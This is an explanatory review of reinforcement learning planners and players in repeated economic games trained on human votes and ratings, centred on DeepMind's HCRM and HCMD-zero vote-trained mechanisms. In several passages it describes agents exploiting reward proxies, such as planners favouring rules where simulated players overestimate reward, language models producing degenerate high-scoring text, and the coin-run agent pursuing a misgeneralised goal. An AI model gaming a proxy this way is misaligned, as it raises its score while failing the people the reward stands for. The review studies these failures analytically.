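# What reinforcement learning agents optimise for in economic games when the reward comes from people

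## Repeated economic games and rewards taken from people

An economic game is a decision problem in which each player's earnings, usually modest sums of money, depend on what the other players do. Economists and psychologists use such games to study cooperation and fairness under controlled conditions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained agents on rewards that come from people (votes, ratings, total earnings, measured attitudes to fairness) and then placed them in games that run over many rounds.

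Some of these agents are players, who decide what to contribute, keep or offer. Others are planners, which set payouts or taxes for the players or decide who interacts with whom. A game's mechanism is the rule that turns players' actions into payouts, and it can be written by a person or learned by a planner. Both kinds of agent are rewarded on a measure of something people care about, but an agent can score well on that measure and still serve those people badly. The main thing to look for in these experiments is whether that happened and how anyone could tell.

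### The three basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* by Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1+b$ and the cooperator gets $-b$. When $b = 0.2$, a player gets 0.2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect and get 0 each, although they would have got 1 each if both had cooperated.

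The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player starts a round with an endowment of $e$ coins, puts $c$ of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor $r$ and splits it equally among the $n$ players, so player $i$ earns

$$e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_j c_j.$$

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner trained on votes in a game with four players and a multiplier of $r = 1.6$. Under an equal split, each coin contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. Suppose all four players hold 10 coins. If they all give everything, the fund grows from 40 to 64 and each takes home 16. If one keeps her 10 coins while the others give theirs, the fund grows from 30 to 48, the three givers get 12 each, and she ends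 up with 22. If everyone reasons as she does, everyone stays at 10. Free riding means keeping one's own resources while benefiting from what others contribute, and in this game it is always the better choice for a selfish player in a single round.

In a common pool game, players draw on a stock that they also have to replenish. The game in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) starts with four players and a pool of 200. Each round, the planner gives player $i$ an amount $e_i$ from the pool, and the player returns $c_i$ and earns $e_i - c_i$. The amount returned is multiplied by 1.4 before it rejoins the pool, which can never exceed 200. The game ends if the pool is empty. The surplus is the players' total earnings across all rounds.

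Repetition changes which choice is best, because the other players can respond. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the other player cooperates until the first defection and never again, and that a reward one round later is worth a fraction $\gamma$ of a reward now. Cooperating throughout is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting brings $1+b$ once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever $\gamma \ge b/(1+b)$, which is only one sixth for $b = 0.2$. Against a player who always cooperates, however, defecting is better in every round, so the value of cooperating depends on the other player. The common pool also links rounds through its stock, because resources that players keep today are missing from it tomorrow, even if nobody retaliates.

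Much of this no longer holds when players know which round is the last. Nobody can respond to a defection in the final round, so a selfish player defects there. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't secure cooperation in the last, so the player defects in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't behave that way. Average contributions in public goods experiments typically start well above zero and then decline, according to *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026). Experimenters often weaken the effect by not telling players when the game will end. In the common pool study by Koster and colleagues, players did not know in advance that they would play 40 rounds.

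### Reinforcement learning and virtual players

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is again the weight on the future. Roughly, the agent plays many games, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual and less likely if they led to less. Another common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

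Agents can learn to cooperate even when their reward does not come from people. Zheng and colleagues describe work in which two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma, each rewarded only with its own payoffs. They cooperate at a high rate when they give weight to both past experience and future reward, and defect when they quickly discard what they have learned and give little weight to future reward. Cooperation by an agent with a human-derived reward therefore does not by itself show that the human part of the reward was responsible. A comparison with the same agent trained only on its own earnings would help test this.

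Reinforcement learning takes many rounds of trial and error. The planner that Koster and colleagues trained in 2022 played more than ten million simulated games of ten rounds each, over 10,000 updates of 1,024 games. Their live sessions had 34 rounds, took 20 to 30 minutes and paid each participant up to £8, so training directly on people was infeasible. The usual substitute is a virtual player, a neural network that imitates human play. Researchers first record people playing under a variety of mechanisms, then fit a network that takes in the history of the game (endowments, contributions, payouts) and predicts how likely the person is to contribute each possible number of coins in the next round. The planner trains against copies of this network.

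The weakness of training a planner with virtual players is that it will try payout rules that no person in the recordings faced. The virtual players' reactions to those rules are extrapolations, and because the planner is rewarded for these reactions, training pushes it towards rules where the extrapolations overestimate its reward. Only tests with live players can check whether people would react as predicted.

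Imitating people is also hard because human populations are mixed. Hausladen and her co-authors studied this mix with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would make observed behaviour likely. Their data cover 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in public goods games. They first grouped players by how their contributions changed over time, then fitted a model in which each player holds one of two hidden intentions, roughly cooperating and defecting, and may switch between them from round to round. In the ten-round games they found six groups. Some players free ride throughout and others give steadily. One group starts near full cooperation and then abruptly stops cooperating for good, while another lowers its contributions towards the end. The players whom earlier studies tended to label "confused" or "other" are a group that Hausladen and her co-authors call Switchers,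 who change intention about every second round and make up 21.4% of all participants.

That figure depends on cut-offs that the researchers chose, and it pools games of different lengths, although Switchers were 41% of players in seven-round games and absent from thirty-round games. The groups are also loose, accounting for only 29.5% of the variation in how contributions developed. But an average can misrepresent the players whatever the exact percentages are. If half of a group gives 10 coins and the other half gives none, the average is 5, which nobody gave, and a planner trained only on players who give 5 has not been trained on the kinds of players it will face.

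### Turning comparisons into a reward

Votes and ratings often arrive as comparisons: a person sees two options and picks one. To train on them, researchers need a number for each option. The standard approach gives option $A$ a score $r(A)$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

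Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to assign scores that made those choices as likely as possible under the formula, assuming that raters answered at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent trained on these scores, and its new behaviour supplied new clips to compare. The raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues also found that continuing to collect comparisons during training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

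Developers of language models use the same method with text instead of clips. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. The objective normally subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the reward model is unreliable on responses far from those the raters saw, so without the penalty the language model learns to produce degenerate text with high scores.

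Pooling raters who disagree is a separate problem that no penalty fixes. If 60% of choices favour $A$ over $B$, the fitted score for $A$ exceeds that for $B$ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. The difference is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards $A$ or 60% of raters always want $A$ and 40% always want $B$. Rawat describes the fitted score as the product of a hidden rule for aggregating people's preferences that nobody explicitly chose.

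### What people want, what the training computes, what the policy does

What people want can differ from the proxy, which is the quantity that training computes and maximises, and both can differ from what the learned policy does. In a common pool game where the proxy is total surplus, players might want an economy that lasts and in which everybody earns something. Total surplus is the same whether four players earn 100 each or one earns 400 and the rest earn nothing. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when all earn the same to 1 when one player has everything, would differ between these cases, but the agent's reward doesn't include it. Reward exploitation means raising the proxy without raising what it stands for. Rule exploitation means gaining from a feature of the game's rules that their designer did not intend, as learned agents do when they find a way to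 avoid a tax.

An agent trained on a perfect proxy can still learn to pursue something other than the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which reaching a coin was the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards in every training level, so the training record could not favour either, and the agent picked up whichever was easier to learn.

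Economic games contain many pairs of rules that produce the same behaviour until the inputs or the other players change. For example, one payout rule might pay players in proportion to the coins they give, and another in proportion to the share of their endowment they give. When endowments are equal, the payouts are the same, so a planner that learned either rule would behave identically. The payouts differ if one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund is then 16 coins, or 25.6 after multiplication by 1.6. The rule based on coins pays 16 to the rich player and 3.2 to each of the others, while the rule based on shares pays everyone 6.4. A change in the other players can have a similar effect. An agent that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with cooperators behave the same as long as everyone around them cooperates. When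 another player defects, only the first agent keeps cooperating with that player.

A few training cases that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one may or may not be enough. If endowments differ in one training game out of a thousand, an agent following the wrong rule loses at most a thousandth of the attainable reward, which may be too little to detect amid the noise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this argument in general terms and proposes minimising the worst-case shortfall in reward instead of the average. The method is guaranteed to work only under idealised training. In practice, it made wrong goals less common but did not eliminate them. However, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

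An agent that behaves poorly under new conditions may have learned the wrong goal, or it may lack the ability to pursue the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only when the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires and its behaviour fits some other goal. These cases are often easy to recognise in a video game. It is much harder to classify a planner that distributes payouts badly under unfamiliar endowments, and a low score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

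### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is how well a policy works with players or conditions that were absent from its training. Experiments test quite different things under that heading:

- New people from the same pool. Koster and colleagues tested their vote-trained planner on participants from the same crowdsourcing platforms, with exclusion lists to keep earlier participants out. Success here shows that the virtual players captured that population reasonably well, and leaves other populations open.
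- New game parameters, such as endowments, growth factors or the number of rounds. In the same study the human recordings contained no games in which one player had 10 coins and the other three had 6 or 8 each, and the live tests included both. The planner had, however, practised on those endowments with virtual players, so the novelty was only partial.
- New co-players, meaning other agents or a population with a different mix of intentions. The mix does vary: in the data that Hausladen and her co-authors pooled, the share of people who gave all or nearly all of their endowment in the first round ranged from 12% in the seven-round games to 43% in the thirty-round games.
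- Players who adapt to the policy. A virtual player reacts to what happens within a game, but once fitted it never learns anything from one game to the next. People do, and given enough games they may hit on a strategy against the planner that nobody in the recordings had any reason to try.

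## Votes as a reward: training an agent to share out public funds

A planner that trains on votes doesn't need anyone to define a fair division in advance, because players only have to say which of two mechanisms they prefer. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained such a planner at DeepMind in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* and named it the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM). It works in the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player, the head, has an endowment of 10 coins in every round. The other three, the tail players, have equal endowments of between 2 and 10 coins. After the players contribute, the planner decides what fraction of the multiplied fund each receives. It can't add money or hold any back.

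In the live version, a group of four plays ten rounds under one mechanism and ten under another, and each player then votes for the one they want to play again for extra money. The chance that a mechanism is chosen equals its share of the votes, so nobody gains by voting strategically. Training simulates this election using virtual players and a formula that replaces the human votes.

### Three ways to divide the fund

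Koster and colleagues compared HCRM with three mechanisms that correspond to familiar views of distributive justice. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s contribution, $e_i$ the endowment and $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ the share of the endowment that the player gives. Let $C$ be the sum of all contributions, $P$ the sum of all four shares, and $r = 1.6$. The payout $y_i$ is then

- $y_i = \dfrac{rC}{4}$ under the strict egalitarian mechanism, which splits the fund equally;
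- $y_i = r\,c_i$ under the libertarian mechanism, which returns each player's own contribution with the growth it earned;
- $y_i = rC\,\dfrac{\rho_i}{P}$ under the liberal egalitarian mechanism, which pays in proportion to the share of the endowment given. The idea is that people answer for their choices and not for the endowment they happened to start with.

In one example round, four players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 and contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. The contributions add up to 11, and multiplying by 1.6 gives a fund of 17.6.

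| Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Players also keep whatever they didn't contribute, so under the strict egalitarian mechanism the player who gave nothing takes home 8.4 coins and the one who gave everything takes home 4.4. Under the liberal egalitarian mechanism, they take home 4 and 8.8 coins, respectively.

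The mechanisms also differ in how much they pay a player for contributing one more coin. If the head player gives 6 coins instead of 5 in this round, her payout rises by 0.4 under the strict egalitarian mechanism, by 1.6 under the libertarian one and by about 1.09 under the liberal egalitarian one. The extra coin costs her 1, so she gains only about 0.09 under the liberal egalitarian mechanism. Under the same mechanism, a tail player who gave 2 coins would get 2.0 back for a third coin. The gap between the head and tail players' returns widens as the tail players get poorer. If the tail players have 2 coins each and everyone gives half, the head player's next coin returns only about 0.91, so she loses by giving it.

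People's behaviour roughly matched these numbers. In an experiment with 756 participants, Koster and colleagues gave the tail players 2, 4 or 10 coins and had groups play under all three mechanisms. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian mechanism and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian mechanism with unequal endowments, tail players quickly learned to give more, while head players' contributions stayed flat and were lower when the tail players were poorer. A planner seeking votes from three tail players therefore has to avoid discouraging the head player, who can put more coins into the fund than any of them.

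### Virtual players and virtual votes

The recordings behind HCRM cover 4,809 ten-round blocks of human play under various mechanisms, including earlier versions of HCRM. The largest group, 1,271 blocks, used endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3, and only 326 used the 10, 4, 4, 4 of the worked round. In nearly half of the blocks, at least one player dropped out and a bot that responded at random took over. Koster and colleagues left the bots' choices out of the fitting, but the remaining players were still reacting to a random partner.

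Each virtual player has a memory of earlier rounds and receives sixteen numbers after every round: the endowment, contribution, contribution as a share of endowment, and payout for each of the four players. The researchers chose the network's size and settings based on its performance on 384 new participants, who played under conditions similar to those planned for the live tests.

Virtual players also have to vote. In pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout received relative to endowment, so the researchers built the voting model on that quantity alone. Let $R_i^A$ be player $i$'s payouts under mechanism $A$, summed over ten rounds and divided by the endowment. The probability of a vote for $A$ over $B$ is

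$$p_i(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_i^A - R_i^B)}}.$$

This is the logistic model again, except that the researchers wrote the score by hand, whereas a reward model would learn it. They also chose the slope of 1.4 and report that a wide range of values led to similar policies.

Suppose that the worked round repeats ten times, with the same contributions under both mechanisms, and that liberal egalitarian stands against libertarian.

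| Player | Extra payout under liberal egalitarian, ten rounds | Divided by endowment | Probability of voting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 10, gives 5 | −36 | −3.6 | 0.6% |
| Has 4, gives 4 | +24 | +6 | 99.98% |
| Has 4, gives 2 | +12 | +3 | 98.5% |
| Has 4, gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The probabilities add up to about 2.49 of 4 votes. Real contributions would not stay fixed, so the virtual players are used to estimate how they would change.

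During training, the planner maximised the formula. The researchers had used human votes to choose which variable to put into it, and new human voters later judged the finished planner. The word "directly" is therefore too strong in the announcement on DeepMind's website, also titled *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), which says that the AI "learns directly to maximise the stated preferences (or votes)" of a group.

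### A rival chosen by tournament

A vote share depends on the opponent, so training needed a rival mechanism, preferably a strong one. Koster and colleagues looked for it in a family of mechanisms with two adjustable numbers, $v$ and $w$:

$$y_i = v\,\frac{rC}{P}\big[w\rho_i + (1-w)\bar\rho_{-i}\big] + (1-v)\,r\big[wc_i + (1-w)\bar c_{-i}\big].$$

The bars stand for averages over the other three players. A higher $w$ makes a player's payout depend more on the player's own contribution and less on everyone else's. A higher $v$ makes payouts depend less on the number of coins contributed and more on the share of endowment contributed. When $w = 1$, the mechanism is libertarian at $v = 0$ and liberal egalitarian at $v = 1$. Payouts are equal when $w = 1/4$, whatever $v$ is.

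They then simulated elections between pairs of mechanisms, with virtual players contributing and voting. In the results for nine mechanisms, which combine values of 0, ½ and 1 for each number, against every opponent liberal egalitarian did at least as well as any of the other eight. It won about 65% of votes against mechanisms that ignore a player's own contribution ($w = 0$) and about 58% against those with $w = ½$. Its lead was much smaller against the other two mechanisms with $w = 1$, where it won 53.3% against libertarian and 50.6% against an even mix of libertarian and liberal egalitarian.

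The liberal egalitarian mechanism became the fixed rival. Its votes came from the same formula that the planner would later maximise. That formula divides payouts by endowment, just as the mechanism divides contributions by endowment, and this similarity may have tilted a comparison as close as 50.6%.

### How the planner learned

The planner is a neural network that takes in the current round's endowments, contributions and shares and outputs four positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying the weights by the fund gives the payouts. The network has no memory, so it can't punish a player for free riding in an earlier round. It also treats all four seats alike, so if two players swap endowments and contributions, they swap payouts.

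On each of the 10,000 updates, the program ran 512 games under the planner and 512 under the rival, with eight different sets of endowments, and paired them to produce 2,048 vote probabilities. The planner's reward was the expected number of votes it received per pair of games, with no bonus for winning a majority.

The algorithm estimates how a small change to the planner's network would change the expected votes. Payouts vary smoothly with the network's weights, but contributions come in whole coins that the virtual players pick at random, so ordinary calculus can't follow the effect through them. Koster and colleagues therefore took the gradient of a substitute,

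$$S = J + \bot(J)\sum_i \sum_{t=2}^{10} \log p\big(\bot(c_i^t)\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected number of votes, $p(c_i^t)$ is the probability that player $i$'s network gave to the contribution it made in round $t$, and $\bot$ marks a number that the algorithm treats as constant. In practice, they subtracted the batch average from $J$ to reduce noise. The first term covers what happens to votes if payouts change while contributions stay as they were. The second makes the contributions seen in high-vote games more likely, by changing the earlier payouts to which virtual players respond. It starts at round 2 because nobody has received a payout before the first contribution.

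The two terms can conflict. Suppose that the planner copies its rival exactly in the worked round, which earns it 2 expected votes out of 4. It then takes one coin per round from the tail player who gave everything and splits it between the other two tail players. If contributions stay fixed for ten rounds, the generous player's probability of voting for the planner falls from 50% to 3%, while the other two rise to 85% each. The expected total rises to 2.23, so with contributions fixed, the reward favours taking coins from the most generous tail player to win votes from the other two.

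HCRM pays roughly by the share of endowment contributed, as its rival does, but gives almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have. The pressure to sanction free riders presumably came through the second term, because virtual players give less when giving doesn't pay, and the fund then shrinks. If so, the most distinctive part of the policy depends on how well the virtual players' reactions match those of people. The second term also sends gradients through the virtual players' networks, so training can search quite efficiently for payouts that produce the desired reaction in them, even if people would react differently.

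After training, HCRM had a slight advantage in simulation over its rival, liberal egalitarian, winning between 51.0% and 51.9% of the virtual players' votes, depending on endowments. Live voters later gave it 54.5%.

### What the vote formula rewards

The voting formula is the proxy here, and it responds more to coins given to poorer players. One extra coin raises the index $R_i$ by 0.25 for a player with an endowment of 4 and by 0.1 for a player with 10. If both players are undecided, a single coin over the whole game raises the chance of the poorer player's vote by about 8.7 percentage points and the richer player's by about 3.5. A planner that maximises expected votes will therefore tend to give coins to the players whose votes they affect most. On this analysis, part of the progressivity in HCRM's payouts came from the researchers' decision to divide by endowment, although Koster and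 colleagues present it as a discovery of the training.

The formula alone doesn't show how large that part is. A player's endowment is the same in both games, so dividing by it affects how reliably the formula has her vote for the mechanism she prefers, but not which one she prefers. In the table above, the three players who aren't indifferent are nearly certain of their votes, and an index based on absolute payouts with a similarly steep slope would produce much the same result. The division matters most in close contests, such as HCRM's against its rival. The tail players are also favoured because they cast three of the four votes and, under payouts by share, respond strongly to being paid. The cleanest test would be to train a second planner on absolute payouts and compare the two policies.

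The human votes give the formula some support. For each of four comparisons (against the three mechanisms above and against a planner trained with self-interested players), Koster and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts votes from the differences between the mechanisms in the voter's relative payout, the voter's absolute payout and the group's total contributions. Only relative payout was significant in all four. The table gives $t$ statistics, the estimated effects divided by their uncertainty; values above about 2 count as significant.

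| HCRM against | Relative payout | Absolute payout | Group contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 |
| Planner trained with self-interested players | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Absolute payout nevertheless has the larger $t$ statistic in two of the four comparisons, including the one against liberal egalitarian, the rival used in training. If both kinds of payout matter to people, an extra coin affects a poorer player's vote more than a richer player's, but the factor could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5. The voting model used 2.5. In the same two comparisons, players also voted for HCRM more often than the three variables predicted, so people liked something about HCRM that the regression didn't include.

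The formula also leaves out coins that players keep. A tail player might give all 4 coins each round under mechanism $A$ and get 3 back, but give nothing and get nothing back under mechanism $B$. Over ten rounds, she would earn 30 coins under $A$ and 40 under $B$. Under the formula, she would almost certainly vote for $A$, because her payouts there are higher by 7.5 times her 4-coin endowment. Each contributed coin adds 1.6 coins to the group's payouts, which the formula counts in full, but only 0.6 to the group's earnings.

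This does little harm to the group, because in this game more contributions always mean more total earnings. The risk is to individuals, whom a planner may induce to give more than they get back. Virtual players limit this risk to the extent that they imitate people who stop giving when they don't get enough back. Actual voters probably do consider their own earnings. After voting, participants answered seven questions about the two mechanisms, and by far the strongest predictor of their vote was which mechanism they said would lead to "you individually doing better".

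### HCMD-zero: an election against a copy of itself

People had to supply the voting formula and the strong rival that HCRM's training needed. The training also faced what Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call a paradox: a good mechanism requires good models of people, which in turn require data from people playing under that mechanism. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, tried to remove the hand-made formula and rival and to gather the data gradually. Their method repeats three steps.

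1. Groups of four people play two ten-round games and vote for the one they prefer. The same planner runs both games, with the same endowments, and the players don't know this. In the first cycle the planner is a network with random weights.
2. The researchers fit virtual players to all the data collected so far, with one model for contributions and another for votes.
3. The planner trains with these virtual players to win votes against a copy of itself, and the improved version runs the games in the next cycle.

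Asking people to choose between two games run by the same planner is useful because the games never turn out the same. In one, a player may start generously and others follow, while in the other contributions collapse. The votes show which outcomes people prefer, and the planner can learn to bring those about.

The voting model is a weighted sum of every player's endowment, contribution and payout in every round, 120 numbers in all. It scores both games with the same weights, and the difference in scores sets the probability of each vote. Unlike HCRM's formula, this model can learn that people value the coins they keep or care about what others receive. Its own weakness is that, under a single fixed mechanism, payouts differ between two games only because contributions differ. If people vote for the game in which everyone gave more, it is hard to tell from the data whether they preferred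 the higher payouts or playing with more generous people.

More training updates per cycle take the planner further from any mechanism that people have played under, so the virtual players have to extrapolate more, but fewer updates mean more cycles and therefore more people. Balaguer and colleagues used 2,000 updates in every cycle except the last, which had 10,000. Their data suggest that limiting the updates was justified, because virtual players fitted to early cycles predicted contributions and votes less and less accurately in later ones, as one would expect if people change their behaviour when the mechanism changes.

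Training took seven cycles and 1,656 participants in 414 groups. Each group played two games before the vote and one after it, for a total of 1,242 games, about a quarter of the 4,809 blocks recorded for HCRM. Balaguer and colleagues also say that HCRM's method, unlike theirs, was not iterative and modelled people only once. This overstates the difference, because the data recorded for HCRM included games played under its earlier versions, and Koster and colleagues describe repeating their whole procedure.

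Repeated data collection opens the training to manipulation. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that participants who know their behaviour will shape the mechanism may try to influence it, for instance by voting against games in which free riders did badly. They say that neither the learning process nor the finished mechanism is guaranteed to resist strategic players.

### What beating the last version guarantees

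If training succeeds, each new planner wins more than half of the virtual votes against the previous version. Whether it would also beat older versions, or mechanisms from outside the sequence, depends on the game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as transitive if, whenever $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, $A$ also beats $C$. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) shows that training an agent against its own last version relies on transitivity, and that without it a series of local improvements can produce no overall improvement.

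Dividing money by vote can easily produce such a cycle. If three voters share 12 coins, the division (5, 4, 3) loses to (3, 5, 4), because the second and third voters each gain a coin. That division loses to (4, 3, 5), which gives the first and third voters one more coin each. But (4, 3, 5) loses to (5, 4, 3), because the first and second voters each gain a coin. A planner that followed this path would win three elections in a row, each by two votes to one, and return to the original division.

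HCMD-zero has some protection against this. Its planner can't favour a seat at the table, so it could only produce a cycle by treating players differently according to what they have or give. The gradual voting model helps too. When the scores $s_i$ that player $i$'s model gives to two mechanisms are close, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and the expected number of votes for $A$ among four players is roughly

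$$2 + \frac{1}{4}\Big(\sum_i s_i^A - \sum_i s_i^B\Big).$$

Each mechanism then has a single total score, and the higher total wins, so no cycle can occur. Small steps in self-play therefore roughly maximise the sum of the players' fitted scores. This sum is an aggregation rule that comes with the voting model, much like the one Rawat describes for pooled human ratings, and nobody chose it as a measure of the common good.

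Balaguer and colleagues checked for cycles by running simulated elections among all the versions they had trained. They found none. Later versions won steadily more votes against earlier ones, with gains shrinking until the seventh version. If cycles had appeared, they suggest, the planner could have been trained against a mixture of past versions. However, all the votes came from the latest virtual players, so any errors in those models would also affect this check. A planner that no longer improves against its earlier versions may also still lose to a mechanism it has never been run against.

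Testing that requires people to vote between HCMD-zero and an outside mechanism, and Balaguer and colleagues held such a vote with liberal egalitarian as the opponent. HCMD-zero won 54.3% of the votes, with $p < 0.06$, just short of the conventional 5% threshold. It received at least half of the votes at every level of tail endowment, while contributions and the balance between productivity and equality were about the same as under its opponent. In their abstract, Balaguer and colleagues write that people "consistently preferred" such planners over "baseline alternatives", and Tacchetti and colleagues later wrote that the method's result was more popular than strong baselines. Both are generous descriptions of a narrow lead over one baseline. Still, HCMD-zero had never encountered liberal egalitarian before, and its share almost matched the 54.5% won by HCRM, which had trained against that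 mechanism for 10,000 updates.

Dividing payouts by endowment may have contributed less to HCRM's progressive policy than one would expect from its formula. HCMD-zero's policy also resembles liberal egalitarian payouts and treats head players harshly when they give little. Yet its voting model, as Balaguer and colleagues describe it, adds up payouts with fixed weights and never divides them by endowment, so a coin counts the same whoever receives it. A planner can evidently learn to favour poorer players without the factor of 2.5, perhaps because they hold three of the four votes.

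## The vote-trained agent with real players

At the end of training, HCRM was ahead of all three canonical mechanisms, but only in votes by virtual players. Koster and colleagues then held elections among new human participants, recruited over about eight months from two crowdsourcing platforms in the UK and the US.

### How the elections worked

Each group first practised for ten rounds under an equal split. It then played two ten-round games, one under HCRM and one under a rival mechanism, with about half the groups playing HCRM first. The tail players each had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. After the vote, the group played four more rounds for money under a mechanism chosen by a random draw weighted by their votes.

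Players knew the two mechanisms only as referees "A" and "B". Nobody explained the payout rules, so players had ten rounds to work out what each referee rewarded. The results screen first showed the payouts under an equal split and then the payouts "after" the referee's action. Under strict egalitarian the two were identical, so the referee appeared to do nothing. Players saw this right after ten practice rounds under the same rule, which may have lost strict egalitarian some votes. Koster and colleagues ran controls with an extra libertarian block after the practice rounds and write that HCRM still won in the conditions they checked, but they don't give the figures.

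A bot replaced any player who timed out twice, and the researchers excluded those games. The main results therefore describe groups in which all four people stayed to the end.

### What HCRM rewards

HCRM pays by share of endowment but almost nothing below about half, and this threshold matters most to a head player who is just under it. Suppose that players with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins give 4, 4, 3 and 1. Under liberal egalitarian, the head player takes home 9.2 coins, and giving a fifth coin would lower that to 9.16. Under a simplified version of HCRM's learned curve, which pays nothing below one half and pays by share from there up, she takes home 6 coins if she gives 4 and about 9.6 if she gives 5.

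The planner can't hold coins back, so it can only punish low contributions when somebody else gives more. If all four players give a quarter of their endowment, they still get the whole fund back. Koster and colleagues describe the result as a strong incentive for head and tail players to compete over who contributes more.

A similar threshold appeared when Balaguer and colleagues trained HCMD-zero on separate recordings and without a fixed rival. When the tail players had 8 coins and gave 2, a head player who gave nothing received about 17% of the fund after four training cycles and 6.1% after seven. The two planners came from the same laboratory and had similar networks, but the threshold is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

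### Predicted and actual votes

HCRM won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarian, 60.8% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian. The last figure is probably a little too high. Koster and colleagues report it as 951 votes out of 1,744, but their breakdown by endowment adds up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%. Their reported total of 4,776 participants in the first three experiments is also consistent only with 1,768.

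The next table sets HCRM's share of the virtual players' votes beside its share of the human votes, both in per cent.

| Endowments | Strict egalitarian, virtual | Strict egalitarian, human | Libertarian, virtual | Libertarian, human | Liberal egalitarian, virtual | Liberal egalitarian, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 60.5 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 62.2 | 51.3 | 43.5 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 54.6 | 66.7 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
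| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 53.0 | 58.3 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 64.2 | 68.8 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 67.5 | 70.7 | 52.1 | 59.8 | 51.9 | 64.5 |

The virtual players ranked the three rivals in the same order as people did and correctly predicted that HCRM would beat each of them overall. Their predictions for particular endowments were much less reliable. They missed by an average of 5.5 percentage points over the fifteen cells, whereas chance alone would produce an average miss of about 3 points if all votes were independent. People liked HCRM more than predicted in eleven of the fifteen cells.

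The virtual players' votes differed most from real players' votes when HCRM faced liberal egalitarian at equal endowments. Liberal egalitarian and libertarian payouts are identical when endowments are equal, so the bottom row contains two runs of the same contest, and the second confirms the gap. The virtual players gave HCRM about 52% of the vote in both runs, while people gave it 64.5% against liberal egalitarian and 59.8% against libertarian, or 63.3% of the 504 votes combined.

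Tacchetti and colleagues suggest a reason. With equal endowments, giving everything is already profitable under the libertarian rule, but players don't know the rule and have to learn this from their payouts. HCRM overcompensates generous players, which presumably helps them learn this faster.

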